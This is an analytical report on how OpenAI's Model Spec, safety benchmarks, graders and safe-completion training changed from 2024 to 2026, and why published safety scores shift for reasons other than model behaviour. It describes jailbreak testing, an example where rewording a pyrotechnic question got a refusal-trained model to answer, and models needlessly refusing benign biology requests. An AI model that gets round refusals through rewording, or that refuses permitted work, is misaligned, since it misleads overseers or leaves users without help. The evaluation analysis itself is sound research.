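### Mental health and emotional reliance

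OpenAI tightened other rules while loosening those on political discussion and suggestive fiction. In October 2025 it extended its self-harm section to cover signs of delusions and mania. Under the extended section, the model should acknowledge users' feelings without reinforcing beliefs that have no basis in reality.

The same revision added a Root-level section called "Respect real-world ties". It discourages responses that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the model, with examples about emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. Suppose a lonely user writes that ChatGPT is the only friend they need, and the model warmly agrees. That reply would not have broken any of the six rules in 2024, but it has conflicted with this section since October 2025.

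The user's message in this case is legitimate, and OpenAI doesn't want the model to refuse it. This revision doesn't ban any new type of request. It can still lower a model's adherence rate without changing its compliance or refusal rates, because responses that used to pass now fail.

### Users under 18

In December 2025 OpenAI added its Under-18 Principles, which apply to users aged 13 to 17 on top of the rules for everyone. With these users, the model should refuse to take part in self-harm, sexualised or violent immersive role-play, dangerous activities, substance misuse and attempts to conceal harm. When there is a credible risk, it should suggest safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult. OpenAI justifies these rules by saying that teenagers benefit from clearer boundaries and less exposure to potentially harmful content. In August 2026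 OpenAI clarified which kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers.

Some of these requests would be a problem from an adult too. Age is most likely to change whether the model should comply when the request is for role-play. A violent adventure story in which the user plays a character may be acceptable for a 30-year-old, but the model should decline the same opening message from a 15-year-old.

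The stricter rules for teenagers will therefore affect a published rate only if the test includes users whom the model should recognise as minors. If OpenAI added conversations with teenagers to a test set that had only included adults, an unchanged model would probably score worse.

### Biology and cybersecurity

The Spec has banned dangerous technical information since its first version. The October 2025 version makes the ban a Root rule and applies it to any step in creating, obtaining or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model can still share general facts, and should confirm, for instance, that the United States regulates the Ebola virus as a dangerous pathogen.

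In May 2024, OpenAI illustrated the difficulty of writing content rules with an example from cybersecurity. A security company may want phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords, to train software that detects them. A scammer would ask for the same emails, so a rule based only on the request has to treat both the same way.

In 2026 OpenAI increasingly handled sensitive requests by checking who was asking. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August describes two access levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, that let approved defenders find security flaws and test fixes in explicitly authorised work. In October the company released GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which has safeguards designed for biological work, to a limited set of approved customers. Both the organisation and the individual user need approval, and the model is not available in ordinary chats.

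This policy is looser for approved specialists, who may get help that an anonymous user can't, while the restrictions on everyone else can stay tight or become tighter. A single compliance rate for cybersecurity requests could therefore rise or fall depending on which group the test represents.

### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and explained it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI arranged the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped most of its detailed instructions on style. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises harm minimisation as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

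The reorganisation changed less than it appears to. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The chain of command was fundamentally the same, and OpenAI had not changed its red lines, which are its commitments that nobody should use its models for purposes such as child abuse, mass surveillance or building weapons of mass destruction.

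OpenAI demoted the rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from Root to User, so users can now explicitly override it. It also changed its description of what Root rules are for, putting less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law. Mowshowitz disliked this change in emphasis but thought that most of the key elements remained. OpenAI wrote in its release note that the revision also "adjusts some behavioral defaults", but didn't name them.

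A new subsection on context may matter more for refusals. It explains how the model should use earlier conversations, stored memories and other evidence to understand what a user wants. Two people who type the same ambiguous question could then receive different answers, both within policy, because one has a history that makes the harmless reading more likely. Tests that use prompts without any history can't measure this effect.

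Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. OpenAI had written in March 2026 that it chose examples near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses. Outsiders in particular lose information when the examples are obvious, because borderline examples are often the only public evidence of where that boundary lies.

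The new text also keeps the caveat that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Cornelißen (2026) puts this caveat at the start of *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, his report for German companies. Even a complete list of rule changes would therefore not show how the models' behaviour has changed.

### OpenAI's reasons and other explanations

OpenAI justified the February 2025 revision by appealing to intellectual freedom, arguing that because AI tools increasingly shape public debate, people should be able to use them to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. In March 2026 it compared AI to basic internet infrastructure and said that it imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only where it thinks they are necessary for the broad range of people who will use AI.

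OpenAI said that pilot studies, in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, had informed some of the changes in the February revision. It conceded that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. In the same post, it acknowledged that policy updates might partly explain why its newer models adhered better to the Spec.

The revision came three weeks after Donald Trump's second inauguration, when many American conservatives were accusing technology companies of censorship. TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI might be trying to win the new administration's favour. OpenAI denied this, saying that it had long believed in giving users more control.

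The timing is weak evidence for a political explanation, because part of the change was under way before the election. In May 2024, OpenAI announced that it was considering whether to permit NSFW content and invited criticism of its principle on persuasion. The political explanation also doesn't fit particularly well with the new Root rule against targeted political persuasion or the later restrictions for teenagers and people in distress.

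Still, OpenAI can act on both principle and self-interest, and it is open about caring for its reputation. One of the three objectives in the 2024 Spec was to "reflect well on OpenAI". In February 2025 OpenAI replaced this with the goal of maintaining its "license to operate", which it explained in the October 2025 version as protection from legal and reputational harm. That goal gives OpenAI a reason to loosen its rules when critics accuse it of censorship, and to tighten them when critics accuse it of harming vulnerable users.

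## What happened to OpenAI's published scores as its rules and tests changed?

When OpenAI issued the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, it reported that its models followed the Spec significantly better than its best system from May 2024. OpenAI acknowledged that "some of this difference may be attributed to policy updates", but believed that most of it came from better alignment, meaning that the models had become better at following the rules.

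Outsiders can check only part of this. Both versions of the Spec are public, and OpenAI released the test prompts, which its models and human experts wrote together to cover each principle in the Spec. It didn't release the systems' responses or the grading instructions with them, and in the text of its announcement it didn't name the older system or give either system's score. Anyone can run the prompts on a current model and grade the answers under both versions of the Spec. But to work out how much of OpenAI's improvement came from changes in the rules and how much from changes in behaviour, they would need to do the same for the May 2024 system.

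OpenAI also didn't say which version of the Spec it used to grade the older system. If it used the new one, the older system lost marks for following the old rules. For example, OpenAI recommended in 2024 that a model decline to argue with a user who insisted that the Earth is flat. A system that did so might have failed a 2025 test of whether it gives critical feedback. The prompts probably favour newer models too, since OpenAI wrote them for the principles of the new Spec. OpenAI may well be right that alignment accounts for most of the improvement, but nobody outside the company can confirm that from the announcement.

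### From the standard tests to the Production Benchmarks

The February prompts cover the whole Spec. OpenAI has a separate series of tests for disallowed content and publishes the results in its system cards and on its *Safety evaluations hub* web page. By 2025 the original tests in this series, the Standard evaluations, had become "relatively saturated". The models scored so close to the maximum that their scores hardly differed.

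OpenAI therefore introduced the harder Production Benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes them as typically very long conversations in which an older model has behaved badly. The model under test has to write an acceptable next response, which is harder than declining a bad request at the start of a new conversation. So a fall from a score near 1 on the Standard evaluations to 0.7 or 0.8 on the Production Benchmarks doesn't mean that a model has become less careful.

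OpenAI has changed the categories in most of its cards since then. The October 2025 card had 13, including new ones for mental health and emotional reliance. In November, OpenAI replaced two hate categories with one and added one for violence. In December, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) had one "illicit" category and one self-harm category instead of two of each.

On 3 March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) again separated violent from nonviolent illicit behaviour, added biology, and left out harassment, personal data and sexual content involving minors. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) restored harassment and sexual content involving minors and removed biology. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) merged harassment into hate because the two overlapped, and renamed violence "gore", defined narrowly as graphic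 or gratuitous content. Violent role-play and help with violent acts count as violent illicit behaviour.

In August OpenAI added six categories for users under 18. In September, with GPT-6 Astra, it added tests of the actions models take as agents and renamed its main measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card of 7 October, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from later that month, both list a further test, MentalHealthBench. The newest card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) of 17 November, puts the assessment of dangerous capabilities near the front, where the Astra card had the results on disallowed content.

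In March 2026 OpenAI changed what some of its scores count. It moved its mental health and emotional reliance tests from fixed conversations to simulated ones, in which an artificial user reacts to whatever the model writes, and added a simulated test for self-harm. OpenAI grades only the model's final response in a fixed conversation, but in a simulated one it grades every response and reports the percentage that stay within policy. A model that writes nine acceptable messages and one bad one in a simulated conversation scores 90%, whereas under the old method it would pass or fail depending on the last message.

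The switch moved scores in both directions. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant had 0.883 in the fixed conversations of December and 0.832 in the simulated ones of March. GPT-5.1 Thinking rose from 0.684 to 0.753. (OpenAI's Instant models answer quickly, while its Thinking models reason at length first.)

### Tests built from earlier failures

OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it biases comparisons against those models.

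Suppose two models each fail on 5% of the same 10,000 conversations, and their failures are independent. A company then builds a test from the 500 conversations on which the first model failed. The second model will fail on about 25 of these, so it scores about 95%, while the first scores close to zero, although the two are equally good. In practice the gap will be smaller, because related models share many weaknesses and a model that answers the same prompt twice may get it right the second time, but the test will still favor the second model. If the company later adds the second model's failures to the test, that model's score will drop too.

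OpenAI's jailbreak test shows how much the choice of test prompts can change a fixed model's score. The test inserts known jailbreaks into requests for disallowed content. In October 2025, OpenAI reported scores for the 15 August version of GPT-5 Instant on four types of request, ranging from 0.926 to 0.967. In November, it reported a single score of 0.683 for the same version, which is lower than all four earlier scores and so can't be an average of them.

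The likely reason is that OpenAI removed the prompts that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely. In the December card, OpenAI explained that it had removed them because the test was otherwise "highly saturated". Two models have exactly the same scores in December as in November, so OpenAI had probably removed the prompts by November.

If the filter was the only change, readers can estimate what share of the prompts OpenAI kept. The filter removes only prompts that every model passed, so the total shrinks while the number of failures stays the same. The August version failed on between 3.3% and 7.4% of the prompts before the filter and 31.7% after it, so OpenAI would have kept between 10% and 23% of them. The same calculation for the 3 October version gives 13% to 29%, and the two ranges overlap between 13% and 23%. The filter alone could therefore explain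 why the August version's measured failure rate more than quadrupled, without any change to the model or the content policy.

In March 2026 OpenAI replaced this test with a harder one, in which the attacker adapts its strategy over several turns. The later cards therefore have no scores comparable to the older ones.

### The mental health claim of October 2025

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 Instant had led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. OpenAI had released the update on 3 October, after working with more than 170 mental health experts.

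The desired behaviour was partly new. OpenAI created the mental health and emotional reliance tests for this launch and then ran them on the August version. That version did badly by a standard OpenAI hadn't yet applied when it released the model. The comparison between the two versions is still fair because OpenAI graded both under the same rules. But it can't show whether the August version met the rules of August, and the series had no earlier test on these two subjects to compare with.

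The 65–80% doesn't match the scores in the same document:

| Category | Failures, 15 August version | Failures, 3 October version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 72.7% | 7.4% | 90% |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% | 95% |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |

None of the four reductions is between 65% and 80%, so OpenAI presumably took its headline from a different measurement, such as ordinary traffic.

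The mental health scores also carry the selection bias, since OpenAI built the new tests around failures by existing models. But this bias is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. GPT-5 Thinking, a different model that OpenAI released the same summer, scored only 0.466 on mental health in November, so being a different model from the August version of GPT-5 Instant isn't enough to score well. A more plausible reason for the October version's 0.926 is that OpenAI had trained it for exactly these situations.

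Two weeks later, the August version's score on emotional reliance had risen from 0.507 to 0.688. Its scores in other categories changed too, including personal data, which rose from 0.876 to 0.966. OpenAI identifies this version by its date, so updates to the model can't explain the differences. The tests, or the way OpenAI graded them, had evidently changed. OpenAI had warned in October that the new tests "may evolve over time".

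In both cards, the October version failed on emotional reliance 95% less often than the August version, but the gain in percentage points shrank from 47 in the October card to 30 in the November card. Mixing scores from the two cards is more misleading. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI introduced in November, scored 0.945 on emotional reliance in the November card. That is 44 points above the August version's score of 0.507 in the October card, but 26 points above its score in the November card.

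The 3 October version scored highest in both cards. GPT-5.1 Instant scored slightly lower on mental health, at 0.883 against 0.944. But when OpenAI compared the two on live users, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly better, though statistical confidence was low because undesired responses are so rare.

### The same models in later cards

OpenAI usually prints older models' scores beside those of a new one, so comparing the cards shows how a single model scored on successive versions of the tests. Each row of the following table is one model in one category, and the columns show when OpenAI published the score. An empty cell means that no card in the series from that period has a score for that model in that category.

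| Model | Category | Oct 2025 | Nov 2025 | Dec 2025 | Mar 2026 | Apr–May 2026 | Jul–Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant (15 August) | Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.688 | | | | |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Nonviolent illicit | | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.656 | 0.907 | |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Nonviolent illicit | | | 0.827 | 0.832 | 0.947 | |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Nonviolent illicit | | | | 0.921 | 0.927 | 0.934 |
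| GPT-5.5 Instant | Nonviolent illicit | | | | | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Nonviolent illicit | | 0.860 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Nonviolent illicit | | | 0.953 | 0.923 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Nonviolent illicit | | | | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | Nonviolent illicit | | | | | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Nonviolent illicit | | | | | | 0.987 |
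| GPT-5.5 Thinking | Hate | | | | | 0.868 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Hate | | | | | 0.827 | 1.000 |

In December 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant scored higher than GPT-5.2 Instant on illicit requests, 0.853 to 0.827. In March 2026, it scored much lower on nonviolent illicit requests, 0.656 to 0.832. By May, it scored 0.907, four points behind GPT-5.2 Instant. The three cards therefore lead to different conclusions about whether OpenAI's December release made its fast model more or less willing to help with illicit requests.

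OpenAI's December "Illicit" category appears to be November's nonviolent illicit test under a shorter name. In November, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.853 on nonviolent and 0.918 on violent illicit requests. A combined category should produce a score between the two, but the model's December score is again exactly 0.853. The reversal therefore probably doesn't come from comparing a broad category with a narrow one.

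Rescoring can also remove most of an improvement that OpenAI has already announced. In March, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking was significantly better than GPT-5.2 Thinking on nonviolent illicit requests, with a perfect score against 0.923. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) listed GPT-5.2 Thinking at 0.993, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's lead shrank from 0.077 to less than 0.01. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, the share of responses that broke the policy fell from 16.3% in the March card to 1.0% in the later one.

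In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "on par with or better than GPT‑5.6 Sol" across all safety evaluations. The Astra card also includes a separate biology test that measures both unsafe responses and needless refusals. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and avoided needless refusals on 97.8% of harmless ones, compared with 98.9% for Sol. In the March card for GPT-5.3 Instant, biology was one of the Production Benchmarks, and all three models scored 1.000 on it.

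### Why policy can't be singled out

OpenAI may have changed its internal policy on illicit behaviour between these cards, and that could produce swings of this size. But several other things changed too, and OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown of what caused the swings.

OpenAI's public rules offer little evidence that a policy change caused GPT-5.1 Instant's drop to 0.656. The main revisions of the Model Spec around that time dealt with teenagers and users in distress, and OpenAI's published verdicts on requests about crime had changed little since 2024. The internal rules are more detailed, so a change in them could still have caused the drop.

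A change in the test prompts could also explain the March scores. OpenAI filtered its jailbreak test and warned that its newest sets might change, so it may have changed the illicit set as well. If it added conversations on which GPT-5.1 Instant had failed, the selection bias would lower that model's score more than its successors', which fits the March card. However, OpenAI hasn't said that it did this, and the recovery to 0.907 in May would require a further change.

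OpenAI has also admitted that its graders made errors. In December it found that "grader issues" had caused some of GPT-5.2 Instant's failures on jailbreaks, while the rest seemed to reflect a real decline on some illicit requests. Staff who reviewed the failures on self-harm prompts with images found responses that the grader had wrongly marked as violations. OpenAI promised to fix the grader in a later version. This kind of fix raises the score of every model that gave such responses, including models that OpenAI no longer updates.

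Sometimes a test marks down responses that the policy allows. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hate in April, below GPT-5.4 Thinking's 0.943. OpenAI investigated and attributed the score to requests to translate text that contained disallowed content; its policies allow such translations. To outsiders, correcting this kind of error looks the same as loosening the policy, because in both cases responses that used to fail now pass.

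A model can change while keeping the same name. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores come from the latest versions of older models, which may differ from the versions it tested at launch. On disallowed sexual content, for example, the original version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.806 in May and 0.836 when OpenAI retested it in August. In the same August table, the May update scored 0.989 and the June update 0.970. A score reported for "GPT-5.5 Instant" without a date could be any of these.

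The reasoning level used in testing also matters. OpenAI tested the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol at the lowest reasoning level available in ChatGPT because most people use that level. It scored 0.914 on disallowed sexual content, while the July version scored 0.948 in the July card. The two scores come from different versions and different cards, and possibly from different amounts of reasoning.

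Finally, some of the movement is chance. OpenAI doesn't state how many conversations each category contains, but the extremism scores since April 2026 suggest that category has 53. All of them are 0.906, 0.925, 0.943, 0.962, 0.981 or 1.000, the scores a model would get by failing between zero and five of 53 conversations. If so, a single response changes the score by almost 0.02, and four responses account for GPT-5.5's apparent decline from its predecessors' 1.000 to 0.925. The gore scores in the July card similarly fit a set of 65 conversations.

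With sets this small, even large gaps can be due to chance. In its May card, OpenAI tested whether differences between two models' results on the same conversations were statistically significant. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.827 for hate, nearly eight points below GPT-5.3 Instant's 0.904, but the difference wasn't significant. Chance is unlikely to explain the changes in GPT-5.1 Instant's score on illicit requests, which fell by 20 points and then rose by 25.

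### Fewer refusals and a higher score

The results for GPT-5.2 Instant suggest that these scores don't always follow refusal rates. In December 2025 OpenAI disclosed that, in its internal testing, the model generally refused fewer requests for mature content, specifically sexualised text. Yet its score for disallowed sexual content was 0.927, up from 0.917 for GPT-5.1 Instant.

Both can be true, because a model can write more of the suggestive fiction that OpenAI allows without breaking any rules. The test may also include few of the requests that the new model had started to accept.

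But OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT to reduce the behaviour for adults, and checked that its existing protections still worked for users it knew to be minors. At least some of the extra compliance was therefore unwelcome, and readers who relied on the published score would have missed it. OpenAI's testing suggested that other disallowed sexual content, including content involving minors, was unaffected, although GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.935 in the category for minors, down from its predecessor's 0.957.

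The rise in the main sexual category didn't last either. GPT-5.2 Instant scored slightly below GPT-5.1 Instant in March (0.926 against 0.930) and above it again in May (0.940 against 0.932). These gaps are small enough to treat the two models as tied.

GPT-5.3 Instant did clearly worse, scoring 0.866 for disallowed sexual content in March, and OpenAI acknowledged this as a regression from both predecessors. OpenAI had designed the model to reduce unnecessary dead ends and caveats, and training a model to decline less often might also make it produce disallowed content. OpenAI didn't draw that connection, and the system card contains no evidence for or against it.

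The May card is the best evidence that the decline was real, because it has new scores for all the older Instant models in one table:

| Model | Disallowed sexual content, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.932 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.940 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.857 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.806 |

The share of responses that broke the policy roughly tripled from GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant, from 6.0% to 19.4%. OpenAI marked the change between the last two models as statistically significant. It reported all four models in one table, which implies that it graded them by the same rules. If so, a stricter policy couldn't easily explain the rise. More likely, the newer models wrote more explicit material. OpenAI relied on a separate filter to keep graphic erotica from users. The May update of GPT-5.5 Instant then raised its score to 0.989.

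### The warning of June 2026

From December 2025 until May 2026, OpenAI told readers only that older models' scores "may vary slightly" from those it had published at launch. This wording understated the change for one model, whose failure rate had dropped from 16.3% to 1.0% in seven weeks.

The first card with a stronger warning appears to be OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (26 June 2026). OpenAI wrote that scores outside the card's own table "should generally not be considered directly comparable" to the new ones, because policies, graders, datasets and other details of measurement change over time. The GPT-5.5 card of 23 April and the GPT-5.5 Instant card of 4 May have only the older wording. OpenAI repeated the warning in the full GPT-5.6 card in July, the August update and the GPT-6 Astra card in September. In August it added "evaluations" to the list of things that change.

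OpenAI's warning includes policies in a list that ends with "other measurement details" and gives them no special weight. OpenAI didn't withdraw any earlier claims, but the warning applies to them in substance because it had been changing categories, prompts and graders since at least October 2025.

According to OpenAI, the scores within one table are there "to shed light on relative performance". Comparing scores within a table is usually better than comparing them across tables, but it can also mislead, as the hate category in the July card shows. OpenAI had by then merged harassment into hate. In the April card, the last for a thinking model before the merger, GPT-5.1 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.808, 0.927 and 0.943 for hate, and between 0.706 and 0.810 for harassment. A merged score should normally fall between a model's two separate ones, but in July OpenAI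 printed the same 0.808, 0.927 and 0.943 for the merged category. Every score for these three models in the July table is identical to the April score for the category it came from, so OpenAI seems to have copied them.

GPT-5.5's scores rose from 0.868 for hate and 0.822 for harassment in April to 1.000 for the merged category in July. Correcting the mistake about translations could explain the change in the hate score, but not the change in the harassment score, so OpenAI had probably changed something else about the test. GPT-5.5 therefore appears nearly six points better than GPT-5.4 Thinking at avoiding hateful content in the July table, after being more than seven points worse in April.

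## What changes when the answer is judged instead of the request?

In 2025 OpenAI changed what it trains its models to do with sensitive requests, as well as its rules, prompts and graders. Until then it had relied on refusal training, which teaches a model to answer allowed requests in full and decline the rest. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions. A model trained this way often gives users part of what they asked for, so the number of requests it responds to no longer shows how often it breaks the rules.

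Refusal training can make a model's response depend on how a question is worded. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, illustrate this weakness with two versions of one question, both asking for the same electrical details of igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a refusal-trained model, fully answered the version that reads like an engineering exercise, down to the components. It replied "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" to the version that begins "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance."

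GPT-5 declined to give the numbers even in the engineering version. It referred the user to fireworks safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

Such questions are "dual-use", meaning the answer could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. If a model can only comply or refuse, its developer has to choose between blocking whole subjects, such as virology, and sometimes giving out dangerous detail.

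### How the training works

OpenAI assigns each safety-related training prompt to a category, such as privacy or erotic content, and writes a specification for each category that defines which outputs are safe.

In the first stage of training, OpenAI adds the specification to the prompt, tells a reasoning model to consult it, and records the model's reasoning and answer. A second model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the original prompt alone, so that it learns to apply the specification without seeing it.

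OpenAI had already used this procedure for o3, but with an instruction to decide whether to comply or refuse. The new instruction offers three options:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe completion, with general guidance and no operational detail, if the content is restricted
- a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives, if the model can't safely fulfil any part of the request

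The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, receives a score for each and adjusts towards higher scores. One grader scores safety, *s*, from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full adherence to the policy. Another scores helpfulness, *h*, also from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and suggesting something useful. The reward is the product:

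r = h × s

These invented scores show how the formula ranks different responses to one dual-use question:

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| General answer | 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| General answer with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Full dangerous instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Refusal training would have rewarded the bare refusal if the policy disallowed the request, but here that refusal gets little reward. Because the formula multiplies the two scores, an answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. Helpfulness can still make up for a small violation, as the borderline answer shows. How strictly the model learns to follow the policy therefore depends on how heavily the safety grader penalizes minor violations.

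OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to judge the response instead of the request. Under the old policy, the model refused any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or too closely resembled such a prompt. Yuan and colleagues consider that policy appropriate for early models such as the GPT-4 of 2023. Under the new policy, the test is whether the response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting and sensitive data can do that, while a general overview usually doesn't.

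The request still matters in one case, when a user states a clear intention to cause harm, such as wanting to blow up a building. The model should then refuse even general information that the policy otherwise allows.

### What the experiments found

In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, identical except that one had refusal training and the other safe-completion training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. This second comparison is more realistic, but it is less informative about the method because the two models differ in many other ways.

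The evaluation used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, two thirds of them about illicit behaviour, and each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model labelled each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious. It then judged whether each response was safe under OpenAI's policy and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

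Helpfulness also rose in both comparisons. In the controlled one, it rose by more than a point on malicious prompts, but some of that gain comes from how the scale is defined. A bare refusal scores 1, safety education scores 2 and useful alternatives score 3, so a model that adds suggestions to its refusals will score higher even if users don't want the suggestions.

The safe-completion model did slightly worse than its comparison model on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor. To measure severity, they had a grader rate the harmfulness of the unsafe responses without seeing the policy, and the models with safe-completion training generally failed less severely. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses had moderate or high potential harm, compared with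 42.7% of o3's. A pass-or-fail score doesn't capture this kind of improvement, because a model that replaced ten dangerous answers with eleven trivial violations would appear to have become less safe.

The safety grades come from OpenAI's own policy, so a separate test with human reviewers is a useful check. The reviewers never saw the policy. For each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five of them compared the two models' responses without knowing which model had written which:

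| Model | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

(The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties.)

The evidence that judging the answer makes a model more helpful is stronger than the evidence that it makes the model safer. On the reviewers' safety scale of 0 to 3, the controlled models averaged 2.51 and 2.57, a statistically significant but small difference. However, reviewers gave the lowest of the four ratings, clearly unsafe, to a third fewer of the safe-completion model's responses.

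The first published scores were also mixed. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5's fast model did significantly better than GPT-4o on illicit requests, which OpenAI credited to safe completions. It did significantly worse on threatening hate and exploitative sexual content, although OpenAI's researchers found that the sexual violations were low in severity.

### One question, three answers

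Suppose a user asks, "What are the most effective strategies car thieves use?" Yuan and colleagues use this kind of question as an example of one that the model may now answer with a broad overview of well-known methods. It could give three quite different responses:

- **Refusal:** it says it can't help with that.
- **General answer:** it explains that thieves look for unlocked doors and keys left inside, and that some relay the signal from a keyless fob.
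- **Detailed answer:** it names the equipment to buy and gives the steps for stealing a particular model of car.

| Measure | Refusal | General answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responded to the request | No | Yes | Yes |
| Within the current policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Helpfulness, 1 to 4 | 1 | 3 or so | Not rated |

A count of responses to disallowed requests puts the general answer with the detailed one. A safe-completion score puts it with the refusal.

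With refusal training this hardly mattered. If a model either refuses or answers in full, and every full answer breaks the policy, its response rate and its safe completion rate add up to 100%, so readers can work out one from the other. General answers count towards both rates, which gives

response rate + safe completion rate = 100% + share of acceptable general answers.

In an invented example, an old model receives 100 questions like the one about car thieves, refuses 70 and gives detailed answers to 30. A new model given the same questions refuses 20, gives general answers to 75 and detailed answers to 5. The response rate rises from 30% to 80%, so in the style of 2023 the new model is "167% more likely to respond". For the same responses, the safe completion rate rises from 70% to 95%, so the new model breaks the policy 83% less often.

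A response rate from 2023 and a safe completion rate from 2026 therefore measure different things even if the prompts are identical, and subtracting either from 100% doesn't make them comparable. OpenAI didn't publish its grading instructions for the 82% claim, so its graders may have accepted some harmless general answers, even though OpenAI wanted the model to refuse disallowed prompts.

Researchers outside OpenAI use the term "safe completion" differently. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that tries to improve safe responses as well as prevent harmful ones. The paper's own method keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives, and the paper calls the result a safe completion. Under OpenAI's training instructions, the same response would count as a refusal with redirection.

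### The safe completion rate

OpenAI changed how it described its tests more slowly than it changed its training. The GPT-5 card still introduced the tests as checks that the model "does not comply with requests" for disallowed content, even though the metric, not_unsafe, already scored the output. In July 2026, OpenAI was still publishing not_unsafe scores for GPT-5.6 under the heading "Disallowed Content".

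With GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI changed the heading to "Safe Completions" and the metric to "safe completion rate", which measures how often the model's "response and actions are not disallowed". OpenAI's October 2026 card also uses the new heading.

The mention of actions matters for agents, which are models that use software on a user's behalf, because an agent could help commit fraud and then write an acceptable final message.

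The new name is a little misleading, because a bare refusal, which earns almost no reward in training, still counts as a safe completion.

OpenAI charts safe handling against helpfulness on legitimate requests and presents Astra as a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning it does better on at least one measure and no worse on the other.

That result doesn't hold for biology, where Astra had slightly more needless refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, found a larger trade-off when it tested Astra with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of benign requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

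SecureBio's BioTIER test also counts "soft" refusals, which are responses that a panel of models judges not to answer the question in substance. SecureBio could therefore count a page of general safety advice as a refusal, while OpenAI could count the same page as a safe completion.

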